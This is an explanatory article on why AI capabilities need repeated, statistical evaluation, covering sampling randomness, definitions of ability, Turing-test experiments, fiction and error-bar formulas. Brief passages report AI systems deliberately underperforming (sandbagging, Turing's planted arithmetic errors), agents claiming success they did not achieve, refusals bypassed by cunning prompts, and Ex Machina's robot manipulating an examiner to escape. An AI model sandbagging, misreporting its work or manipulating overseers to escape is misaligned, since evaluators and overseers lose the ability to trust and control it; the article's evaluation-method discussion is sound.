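# Why no single test settles what an AI system can do: repeated, statistical evaluation of capabilities

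## What a capability is and how it is tested

Capability evaluation is the practice of finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. An evaluator gives the system tasks, scores the results and infers from the scores how the system would do on other tasks of the same kind. For most of what people want to know about present-day AI, no single test gives a permanent answer, partly because of how these systems produce their answers. An estimate of what a system can do rests on many attempts under stated conditions, and it goes out of date as the conditions change. Fiction and popular readings of Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by its conversation instead present one test that settles for good whether a machine has some property.

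A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, adds that token to the text and starts again. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the model can answer the same question correctly now and incorrectly a minute later.

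A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero it always takes the highest-scoring one. Even at zero, a model can give different outputs for the same input. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause is that a server processes several users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, and the order can change the sum because computers round as they add. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes to 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes to 0.1. When two tokens have almost equal scores, such a difference can be enough to swap them, and the model then continues from a different text. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran one coding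 model at temperature zero ten times on the same 500 software problems. It solved 18.2% in its worst run and 21.4% in its best. Across their experiments, two runs at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

A model can run alone, taking in a question and returning text, or inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. For example, when the model writes a request to run a program, the scaffold runs the program, adds the result to the text and returns all of it to the model for the next step. Bjarnason and colleagues define an agent as one model paired with one scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

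An evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a way of running the system on them and a scoring rule. One attempt at one task is a trial. The scoring rule needs care because an agent can claim success without achieving it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent can end a trial by saying it has booked the flight, but the scoring rule should check whether a reservation exists in the database. Each task has its own success rate, the probability that a trial succeeds under the stated conditions, which might be 90% on one task and 50% on another.

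Developers run evaluations to choose between versions of a model, to catch changes that break something, and to learn before release whether a model could help with, for example, a cyberattack. Outside groups, including the non-profit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, also test leading developers' models, with a focus on dangerous abilities. All of them want to predict what a model will do after the test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, compares these evaluations to university entrance exams, which admissions offices value for predicting how applicants will do over the next few years.

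### Performance and underlying ability

A forecast needs something stable behind the scores. Since Noam Chomsky's work of the 1960s, cognitive scientists have called this underlying capacity competence and distinguished it from performance, which is what a person does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with a student who cheats and passes without knowing the subject, and another who knows it but fails out of nerves. Because "knowing" is a loaded word for a machine, they define performance as how closely behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They object that researchers apply only half of the distinction to language models, readily suspecting that a model passed without the competence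 being tested but seldom asking whether a model that failed had the competence and something else interfered.

A test sometimes requires a skill other than the one it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2024 experiment in which Hu and Frank tested models' grasp of English grammar in two ways. They asked the models outright which of two sentences was better, and they also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because it did not require the model to judge grammar as well as follow it.

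Sometimes a model makes an error because it does too little computation before answering. Researchers tested an experimental model that can take more or fewer internal steps before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars who needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big when it took few steps, but settled on "glow sticks" when it took more. A competing process inside the model can also cause errors. Small networks that had already learned a general method for a kind of addition kept making errors until they lost the answers they had memorised.

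Even the language of a test can affect the score on tasks that seem not to depend on language. *Skill Issue* (2026) tested three small models on abstract games, including Nim and a simplified poker, in several languages. The boards, legal moves and best strategies were the same in every language. All three models did best in English on average, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest languages, though Gemma's performance varied much less across languages than Qwen's. A score from the Hebrew version alone would tend to understate Qwen's skill at these games.

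Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, put the general point into a formula:

$$s = \mathcal{M}(D, \pi, \delta, \rho, f) + \epsilon$$

Here $s$ is the score, $D$ the set of test questions, $\pi$ the prompting method, $\delta$ the method of sampling tokens, $\rho$ the scoring rule, $f$ the model and $\epsilon$ noise. The formula is meant as a reminder that the model is one of five inputs, so a change in the score may come from any of the other four or from the noise. It isn't meant for calculation.

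Evaluators would like to report a fact about $f$. Burden's example is a system that finds its way through mazes. An evaluator can report the share of test mazes the system solved, but that share will rise if someone adds easy mazes. The evaluator can instead report the largest maze the system solves reliably, which does not change with the mix of mazes. This second result is harder to produce because it requires knowing what makes a maze difficult, but it is the useful one for predicting how the system will do in a maze nobody has tried.

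A capability is what a system would reliably succeed at under stated conditions, rather than what it did on one occasion. The most important words in that definition are "would" and "reliably".

### Reliable success, if the system tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin give what they take to be the working definition among machine-learning researchers, that a model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably does X. For a language model, the conditions include the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and the scaffold. Harding and Sharadin reach this definition by correcting a simpler one, that a system has an ability if it succeeds on a single question and lacks it if it fails. Their example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he correctly identifies one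 forgery, he may have guessed, so he needs to see many vases. He may also have the ability but fail because the room is dark, so the conditions have to vary too.

Kevin could still pass the test without being able to spot forgeries. He may remember the labels from seeing these vases before, or he may be sorting them by wear, if the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. Models do both. BERT, an early language model, scored well on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but in 2019 McCoy and colleagues showed that much of its score came from crude rules, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. It did worse on sentences they wrote to defeat those rules. GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard collection of problems about cause and effect.

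To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea about human ability, the conditional analysis, which says that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. In their version, a model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which, across a range of questions, it reliably succeeds at X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output.

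"Trying" here doesn't require will or intention. A good explanation predicts what would have happened had things been different, so we can test whether a model is trying to add by changing the question. Suppose it answers 57 when asked for 23 plus 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the user has told the model to output 57 whatever the question, it will answer 23 plus 34 correctly but still output 57 when the numbers change, so it is not adding. If the user has asked for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model outputs 57, rewording the question will probably change the answer, so it is not adding then either. A model can also try to add and fail. If it adds the columns but never carries, its answers will change when the numbers do and stay the same when only the wording changes, but they will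 often be wrong.

An evaluator following this method discards the outputs that were not attempts and counts successes among the rest. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence is weak if only a few attempts remain. They also admit that the method works better for some abilities than for others. It is less suited to translation, for example, because almost any change to a sentence matters to its translation, which leaves nothing to hold fixed. Two explanations may also fit all of a model's behaviour equally well, and someone would then have to look inside the model to decide between them.

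The test is defined for a single output, but a model that samples may change its answer even when the question stays the same. To judge whether the model tried, an evaluator therefore has to ask the question repeatedly, before and after the rewording, and compare how often each answer comes up.

The word "reliably" fixes a separate problem with the old analysis. If a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, a strict reading implies that she could not make it, which seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives this as a standard counterexample. It also surveys newer theories, including Jaster's, on which a person has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. The idea of ability does not determine how high that proportion must be. Harding and Sharadin let the threshold vary with the stakes.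 For a harmful ability such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be reason for concern. Ability also varies in degree with the range of circumstances in which someone can succeed. A tennis player who can serve only in still air on a good court has less of an ability than one who can serve in a gale. Saying only that a system "can" do something leaves out how often it succeeds and in what range of circumstances.

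### Hard cases

Anthony Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. He was able to hit it in the thin sense that he did, but his next throw would probably miss. Harding and Sharadin give a purer case, an imaginary model named UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM could produce by luck any proof that a real language model has ever written. Even if it did, it would not have the capability under the definition, because its output does not respond to the question, so it was not trying, and because it would almost never succeed again.

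A right answer that the scoring rule rejects is a harder case, because it can mean two different things. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at first scored 42% on it. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's developers, reports that a different scaffold raised the score to 78% and that correcting faults in nine tasks raised it to 95%. According to Anthropic, one fault was that the scoring rule required 96.124991… and marked 96.12 wrong, even though the model had succeeded. The post adds that such faults had hardly shown when the best agents scored around 20%, because weak agents seldom got far enough to run into them.

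Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found that their model's score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, fell to 25.14 after a further round of training. The model could still reason, but it often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because the training had left out the signal that teaches a model when to stop. When they restored the signal and used the same training data, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra training. The failure to stop was still a real defect that any user would have noticed, and a person who wanted usable answers was right to mark the model down for it. The correct verdict depends on whether the capability being tested is "solve the problem" or "solve the problem and stop", and the evaluator has to specify which.

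A model may also show a skill only when it has access to a tool. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched people on puzzles about analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell tried the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked any general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models of that generation did badly unless they could run a program to count. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap, since people also have to count but can look back at the shuffled alphabet as they do.

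When a model needs a tool to solve the puzzles, people can disagree about whether the ability belongs to the model alone or to the model with the tool. Harding and Sharadin count only the parameters and architecture as the model, and treat tools as background conditions. On their definition, a model that can solve the puzzles only with the tool still has the ability. This reasoning can be taken too far, since a model that passes every sum to a calculator shows some ability to judge when to use one, but not much ability at arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin concede that the boundary is largely a matter of convention, and that once a scaffold is elaborate enough, it makes more sense to call the result a new model. Most of the disagreement goes away once the claim mentions the tool. Someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know both that it solves the shuffled puzzles when it can run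 programs and that it does not solve them otherwise.

Something may also block an ability that is otherwise intact. A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam will not break when struck, but it is still just as fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask. Many commercial models come with a filter that screens their output, and Harding and Sharadin ask what to say if such a filter stopped every harmful text. The model could still produce harmful text, even though the product, which combines the model and the filter, could not. An evaluation with the filter on shows what a customer can get out of the product, but not what a thief could do with an unfiltered copy of the model.

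### When the system cannot try

The best-known objection to conditional analyses is Keith Lehrer's, from 1968. He imagines being offered a bowl of candy with small red sugar balls in it, which he has a pathological horror of, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. The conditional is true, because he would take one if he chose to. But he cannot choose to, so he is unable to take one.

Language models come close to this case. Developers train them on human ratings of their answers, partly to stop them producing things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training, as it works in practice, mostly leaves the ability in place and changes how often the model tries, since a cunning prompt or a little further training brings the behaviour back. If the training worked perfectly and no prompt could get the model to try, it might still be true that the model would succeed if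 it tried, but most people would want to say that the training had removed the ability.

Harding and Sharadin propose borrowing a repair from Mandelkern and colleagues: an agent can do X if some action is practically available to it and it would do X if it tried that action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "practically available" is itself a notion of ability, so for human beings the repair assumes part of what it was meant to explain. To avoid this circularity for models, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is by the probability that the model produces a text that counts as performing it, which can be estimated.

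How often a model attempts a task is hard to measure when the rate is low. To rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of one attempt in ten million requests, an evaluator would need about 30 million trials without a single attempt, yet a popular chatbot handles enough requests that even this rate would produce some attempts. Evaluators also have to report both how often the model tries and how often it succeeds when it does. If a model refuses 999 of every 1,000 requests and carries out the remaining one flawlessly, its overall success rate is 0.1%, but its success rate when it tries is 100%. Ordinary users will encounter the first rate, while someone who has found a way around the refusals will encounter the second.

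### What a complete claim contains

The claim "This model can fix software bugs" therefore can't be checked until it names the task family (the range of bugs it covers), the conditions, and the success rate. Bjarnason and colleagues report all three for Devstral-2, a model from the French company Mistral. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and similar requests from public software projects. With a temperature of 0.2 and a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote themselves, it solved 63.5% of the problems at the first attempt, averaged over ten runs. When they ran it on the same problems at the same temperature in a more elaborate scaffold built by other researchers, it averaged 34.9%.

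## The single decisive test in Turing's proposal and in fiction

Turing's proposal is closer to measured success rates like these than to the single decisive test that people remember. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a question about a party game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

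One game can't show how often interrogators go wrong, so an experimenter has to run many games with a machine and many with a man, and compare the two error rates. When Turing considered trying the game on the computers of 1950, he imagined using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and two others, he replaced the interrogator with a jury. Each jury still had to judge "quite a number of times", sometimes with a real man at the other end, and the machine had to fool a considerable proportion of the jurors.

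In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. In 2014, at an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed his test after about a third of the judges took it for human. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the organisers had mistaken Turing's forecast for his criterion for passing. Turing was much less optimistic about a version of the game with no questions barred. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said on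 the radio in 1952 that it would take at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance at it.

Turing also doubted that a failure would show much. If a man pretended to be a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, even though he can think. A machine might likewise think in its own way and fail to pass as a man. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine did play well.

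Turing didn't expect the machine to do its best at everything. An interrogator could recognize a machine that added perfectly, so he supposed that its programmers would make it introduce mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error. Anyone who used such a conversation to measure the machine's arithmetic would underestimate its ability.

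### How researchers have run the game

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with psychology students in San Diego and people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine in side-by-side windows, then chose which was the human. Someone who guesses will choose the machine half the time, so Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if interrogators did no better than guessing.

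Interrogators who aren't paying attention will also do no better than guessing. To check for this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human in only 23% of its games, so they could spot a poor imitation. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games, more often than they chose the real person. In those games, GPT-4.5 was prompted to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The figure fell to 36% when the prompt included background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, but no description of a character.

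Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result when they followed Turing's description more closely, with no time limit and with games between a man and a woman for comparison. GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed badly by Turing's own comparison. Interrogators correctly identified it in 36 of 37 games, after 14 minutes on average, but were right in only 16 of 37 games between a man and a woman.

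The evidence is weak for Temtsin and colleagues' suggestion that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. In their own data, longer games didn't lead to significantly more accurate verdicts, and when Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 15-minute games, interrogators still chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time. The prompt is a more likely cause. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally and in no more than two sentences, whereas the successful prompt in San Diego called for slang. But the models differed too, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

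Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, moved the game to Finland. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, because models see much less Finnish than English in training. So that their own skill at writing prompts would not affect the result, they gave the model the same description of the experiment that the human players received and had it write its own prompt. Of the 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had announced in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, so it passed. This criterion is easier to meet in a small experiment, since chance variation can hide a real difference. By the usual calculation, this result from 36 games is compatible with a true accuracy of about two in three.

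| Experiment | System | Conditions | Games | Interrogator took the machine for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 playing a character | English, 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with no character | English, 5 minutes | 141 | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | English, 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 playing a character | English, 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
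| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo playing a student | English, no time limit | 37 | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 with its own prompt | Finnish, no time limit | 36 | 44%, with 8% undecided |

### Why a pass did not end the argument

Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his sample questions concern poetry, arithmetic and chess. When Jones and Bergen ran the test in San Diego and online, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A system can pass under these conditions without anyone learning whether it can play chess. Ignorance could even help a system pass, because interrogators tended to be right when they judged a witness human for not knowing something that an AI would know. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures humanlikeness more directly than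 intelligence, and say that no single test of intelligence could be decisive.

Passing also depends on who asks the questions, so a model can pass with one group of people and fail with another. In the Finnish games, judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human, but their judgments based on language were wrong more often than right. They did better when they probed for the known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier game among rock climbers, in which a model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

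Speech also makes a difference. Turing wanted typed answers so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations. In English conversations, listeners judged the best system to be human 31% of the time, compared with 87% for human speakers. These listeners were not choosing between a person and a machine, so the 31% can't be compared directly with the rates in the table.

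Philosophers also disagree about whether reaching the level that Turing forecast would show thought or intelligence, and more games would not resolve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates that question from whether machines would reach the level, which the experiments address. In *Rethinking Turing’s test and the philosophical implications*, Proudfoot describes two standard readings of Turing. On the behaviourist reading, thinking just is the capacity to behave as the test requires, so a machine that can reliably pass thinks. On the inductive reading, a pass is good evidence of thinking, but other evidence could outweigh it. Proudfoot rejects both. The behaviourist reading in particular fits badly with Turing's remark on the radio that he did not want to define thinking.

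Jones and Bergen's experiments still provide good evidence of a capability in the sense defined earlier. Given a suitable prompt, GPT-4.5 can reliably pass for a person in a five-minute typed conversation with people who have no special training. This matters to anyone worried about fraud, but the phrase "passed the Turing test" suggests a more general conclusion about machines than the experiments support.

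### Tests in fiction

In Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the bounty hunter Rick Deckard identifies escaped androids before killing them by using the Voigt-Kampff test, which is supposed to detect empathy. He describes situations, many of them involving harm to animals, while his instruments record blushing and tension in the eye muscles. The police already doubt the test, because a new type of android has appeared and Deckard's superior worries that some psychiatric patients with flattened emotions would fail despite being human. Deckard visits the manufacturer to try the test on a woman named Rachael, and concludes that she is an android. The company replies that she is a human who grew up on a spaceship and never learned the usual reactions. Deckard almost accepts that his test is worthless. Then he remarks that his briefcase is made from the skin of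 human babies. Rachael reacts correctly but a moment too late, and he knows that his first verdict was right.

Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982), which spells the name Voight-Kampff, keeps the scene but makes the number of questions the difficulty. The head of the company asks to see a negative result on a human before he supplies an android, and he offers Rachael as the human. Deckard usually needs twenty or thirty cross-referenced questions to spot an android, but he needs more than a hundred to identify Rachael as one. If he had stopped at his usual number, he would presumably have concluded that she was human.

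The examiner in Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) misunderstands the test he is conducting. Nathan, who runs a search-engine company, invites a young programmer named Caleb to his remote house to judge whether a robot, Ava, is conscious. Caleb points out that in Turing's game the machine is hidden. Nathan answers that Ava would easily pass that version, and that he wants to know whether Caleb will think she is conscious even when he can see that she is a machine. Over several sessions Caleb comes to trust her. Nathan eventually admits that he was testing whether Ava could get Caleb to help her escape, and that he chose Caleb for that purpose. Nathan is mistaken too, because he assumes he can still stop the escape when Caleb has already reprogrammed the locks. Ava gets out, Nathan dies, and Caleb is left shut in the house.

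Nathan's test comes closest of these to an evaluation of capability. He wants to know whether Ava can plan and manipulate someone, so he gives her a task that requires both. The result is convincing, but she produces it by escaping, which he needed to prevent.

In Isaac Asimov's story "Evidence" (1946), robots obey three built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A politician accuses Stephen Byerley, a candidate for mayor, of being a robot, and Byerley refuses an X-ray. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that if Byerley breaks one of the laws, he can't be a robot, but if he keeps them, he may simply be a very good man. At a public meeting, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him, and Byerley does. Calvin declares him human, and he wins the election. She later points out that a robot could have hit the heckler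 if the heckler was also a robot. Byerley could therefore have staged the blow that convinced the voters, and Asimov leaves open whether he did.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an engineer at a space station loses his temper and tells a robot to get lost. The robot takes this literally and hides among 62 others that look the same. Unlike them, it need not rescue people in danger, because its makers removed the part of the first law about inaction. Calvin interviews all 63 robots and learns nothing. She then has a heavy weight dropped towards a man and deflected at the last moment, and all 63 jump up to save him. She repeats the test after telling them that electric cables will destroy any robot that tries to reach him. The ordinary robots should go anyway, because the law puts a human life above their own, and the hidden one should stay in its seat. This time none of them moves, because the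 hidden robot has persuaded the others that a robot destroyed on the way can't save anybody.

Repeating either test would not help Calvin, because the robot adapts its behaviour to each one. She finds it by using knowledge that only it has. She says that deadly gamma rays block the way to the man, but uses harmless infrared. The hidden robot has learned at the station to tell the two apart. It forgets that the others have not, and is the only one to get up.

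### Six assumptions

It would be unfair to blame these writers for the idea of a single decisive test, because their plots mostly depend on tests that mislead someone. The tests are also usually about whether a character is human or has a mind, not what the character can do. The voters in "Evidence", Caleb when he arrives at the house, and the organisers of the 2014 event are the ones who believe in a decisive test. Their belief rests on six assumptions, which can be considered separately.

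1. The property shows itself in one sitting. This is reasonable for the question about Byerley, since nobody is a robot on Monday and a man on Tuesday. It is much less reasonable for a capability, because a system with a 60% success rate will succeed on some attempts and fail on others without having changed at all.

2. The examiner's effort does not matter. Deckard would have reached a different verdict on Rachael with thirty questions than he did with a hundred. With language models, effort also goes into helping the subject, and Jones and Bergen doubled GPT-4.5's rate by giving it a character to play.

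3. A pass and a fail are equally conclusive. Calvin denies this about the three laws, and Turing denied it about his game, where a machine that failed might still be able to think.

4. The questions asked stand for those not asked. Many of Deckard's questions involve animals because, in the world of the novel, most animals have died out and people treasure the ones that remain. He takes a person's feelings about animals to represent empathy in general. The company's story about the spaceship is plausible because someone could have empathy and not share that particular custom.

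5. The subject does not hold back. The designers of the Voigt-Kampff test allowed for lying, which is why Deckard measures blushing and doesn't rely on what people tell him. Most tests of language models have no such safeguard, and they score whatever text the model produces. Deliberate underperformance, now known as sandbagging, is what Turing recommended for the arithmetic questions.

6. The verdict lasts. In Dick's novel, intelligence tests stopped catching androids years before the story begins, and the new model threatens to make the empathy test obsolete too. Something similar happened between Jones and Bergen's experiments. They could not include GPT-4.5 in their 15-minute games, because OpenAI had already retired it, and had to use GPT-5. The interrogators can change as well. Jones and Bergen expect people to revise their ideas of how a machine talks as they meet more of them, so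 a model that passes this year could fail later without any change to the model.

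## Why one attempt is not enough: success rates and error bars

Suppose a system succeeds at a task in 10% of trials. An examiner who runs one trial will see a failure nine times in ten and will probably conclude that the system can't do the task. An examiner who runs ten trials will see at least one success 65% of the time, because the chance of ten failures in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A system that succeeds 90% of the time will usually look dependable after one trial, but it will get through ten trials without a failure only 35% of the time.

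### At least once, or every time

Researchers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all $k$ succeed. If a task has success rate $p$ and the trials are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

| Success rate in one trial | pass@3 | pass@10 | pass^3 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 0.1% | under 0.0001% |
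| 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97% | 90% |

Pass@k measures whether a system can succeed when it is allowed several attempts. This matters when someone can easily recognise a success. A programmer with a good set of automatic checks can run a model ten times and keep the version that passes, and an attacker trying to break into a computer needs only one attempt to work. Pass^k shows whether people can rely on the system unsupervised. If a flight-booking agent succeeds 90% of the time and ten customers use it, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will not get a ticket.

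For a single task, pass@k and pass^k both follow from $p$, but for a set of tasks they don't follow from the average score. If a model averages 50% because it has a 50% success rate on every task, its pass@10 is 99.9% and its pass^10 is 0.1%. If it averages 50% because it always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the other half, both figures are 50%, however many trials are run. An evaluator therefore has to estimate pass@k for each task and then average the estimates.

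Even on one task, putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a pass@k that is too low on average. The usual remedy is to run more than $k$ trials and calculate the fraction of all possible groups of $k$ that contain a success. For example, with 2 successes in 20 trials, 76% of the possible groups of ten contain at least one, whereas the formula with $p$ = 10% gives 65%. Both methods require independent trials, and the trials are not independent if the scaffold lets the model read its notes from earlier attempts.

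### Tasks as a sample

An evaluation rarely concerns only the tasks in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of questions that nobody has written down. The quantity of interest is $\mu$, the model's average score over that whole population, and the average score on the test, $\bar{s}$, is an estimate of it. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value. For $n$ independent questions it is

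$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n}}$$

where $\text{Var}(s)$ is the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. When every score is either 0 or 1, this becomes $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. So a model that solves 60 of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval from about 50% to 70%. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

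The error has two sources. Miller writes the score on question $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score on that question over many attempts and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one attempt. The variance of the final estimate then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

The term $\text{Var}(x)$ comes from the choice of questions, since another sample might have been easier or harder. The term $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$, the average variance of $\epsilon_i$, comes from random variation in the answers.

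Rerunning a test on the same problems shows only how much the score varies because the model's answers change. In Bjarnason and colleagues' ten runs at temperature zero, the best and worst scores were 3.2 points apart. For a score of about 20% on 500 problems, Miller's formula gives an interval about 7 points wide, because it also accounts for how the score could change with a different set of 500 problems.

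### What repetition can buy

If the model answers each question $K$ times and the evaluator averages the results, the variance due to the answers shrinks to $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K$. The variance due to the choice of questions stays the same, and each additional answer helps less than the one before.

Miller considers a model whose success rates on different questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. $\text{Var}(x)$ is then 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is 1/6, so two thirds of the total variance comes from randomness in the answers. Answering every question twice removes a third of the total variance, four answers remove half, and six remove five ninths. More answers can never remove more than two thirds, and removing that much would make the confidence interval 42% narrower.

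Repetition can help much less on real coding problems. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LetCode, a website where programmers practise, and ran each model five times on every problem under each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times, so repetition had little random variation to average out. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. For the median model, adding about 34 problems to the 99 would narrow the interval as much as repeating the original problems without limit.

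New problems cost money, though, because someone has to write and check them, and models must not have seen them in training. If a new problem costs $c_p$ and one answer costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of answers per problem is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{\text{Var}(x)} \cdot \frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

With their data, repetition is worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five answers per problem is the best choice when it costs about 88 times as much. They consider separating the two parts of the variance a better reason to repeat than precision. This is impossible with a single run, but two or three runs are enough for a usable estimate.

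These limits apply to one set of problems at a temperature of 0.3. Answers would vary more at a higher temperature, or on a set with more problems of middling difficulty for the model. The ratio of answer variance to question variance is 2 in Miller's evenly spread case, while the median in the LeetCode experiment was 0.34. An evaluator deciding how often to repeat has to measure that ratio on a pilot run.

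Setting the temperature to zero removes the luck from each answer with less computation than repeated sampling, but Miller advises against it. Consider true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so it always gets a question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as for one answer per question at the original temperature, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. The average score can also change. If the chances range evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%, though the model itself has not changed.

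Miller prefers to score the model by the probability it gives to the correct answer. This removes the luck, but it works only when the model answers immediately. For a task that takes many steps, the evaluator has to sample.

### Tasks that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each question is a separate draw from the population. Many evaluations break this assumption. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several of them wrong together. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists use for surveys of whole households or schools:

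$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

For each group $c$, the evaluator adds up how far its scores lie above or below the overall average, then squares the total. If the scores in a group are unrelated, the highs and lows mostly cancel, and the resulting standard error is close to the ordinary one. If the scores rise and fall together, the totals are large, and the group counts for little more than one question.

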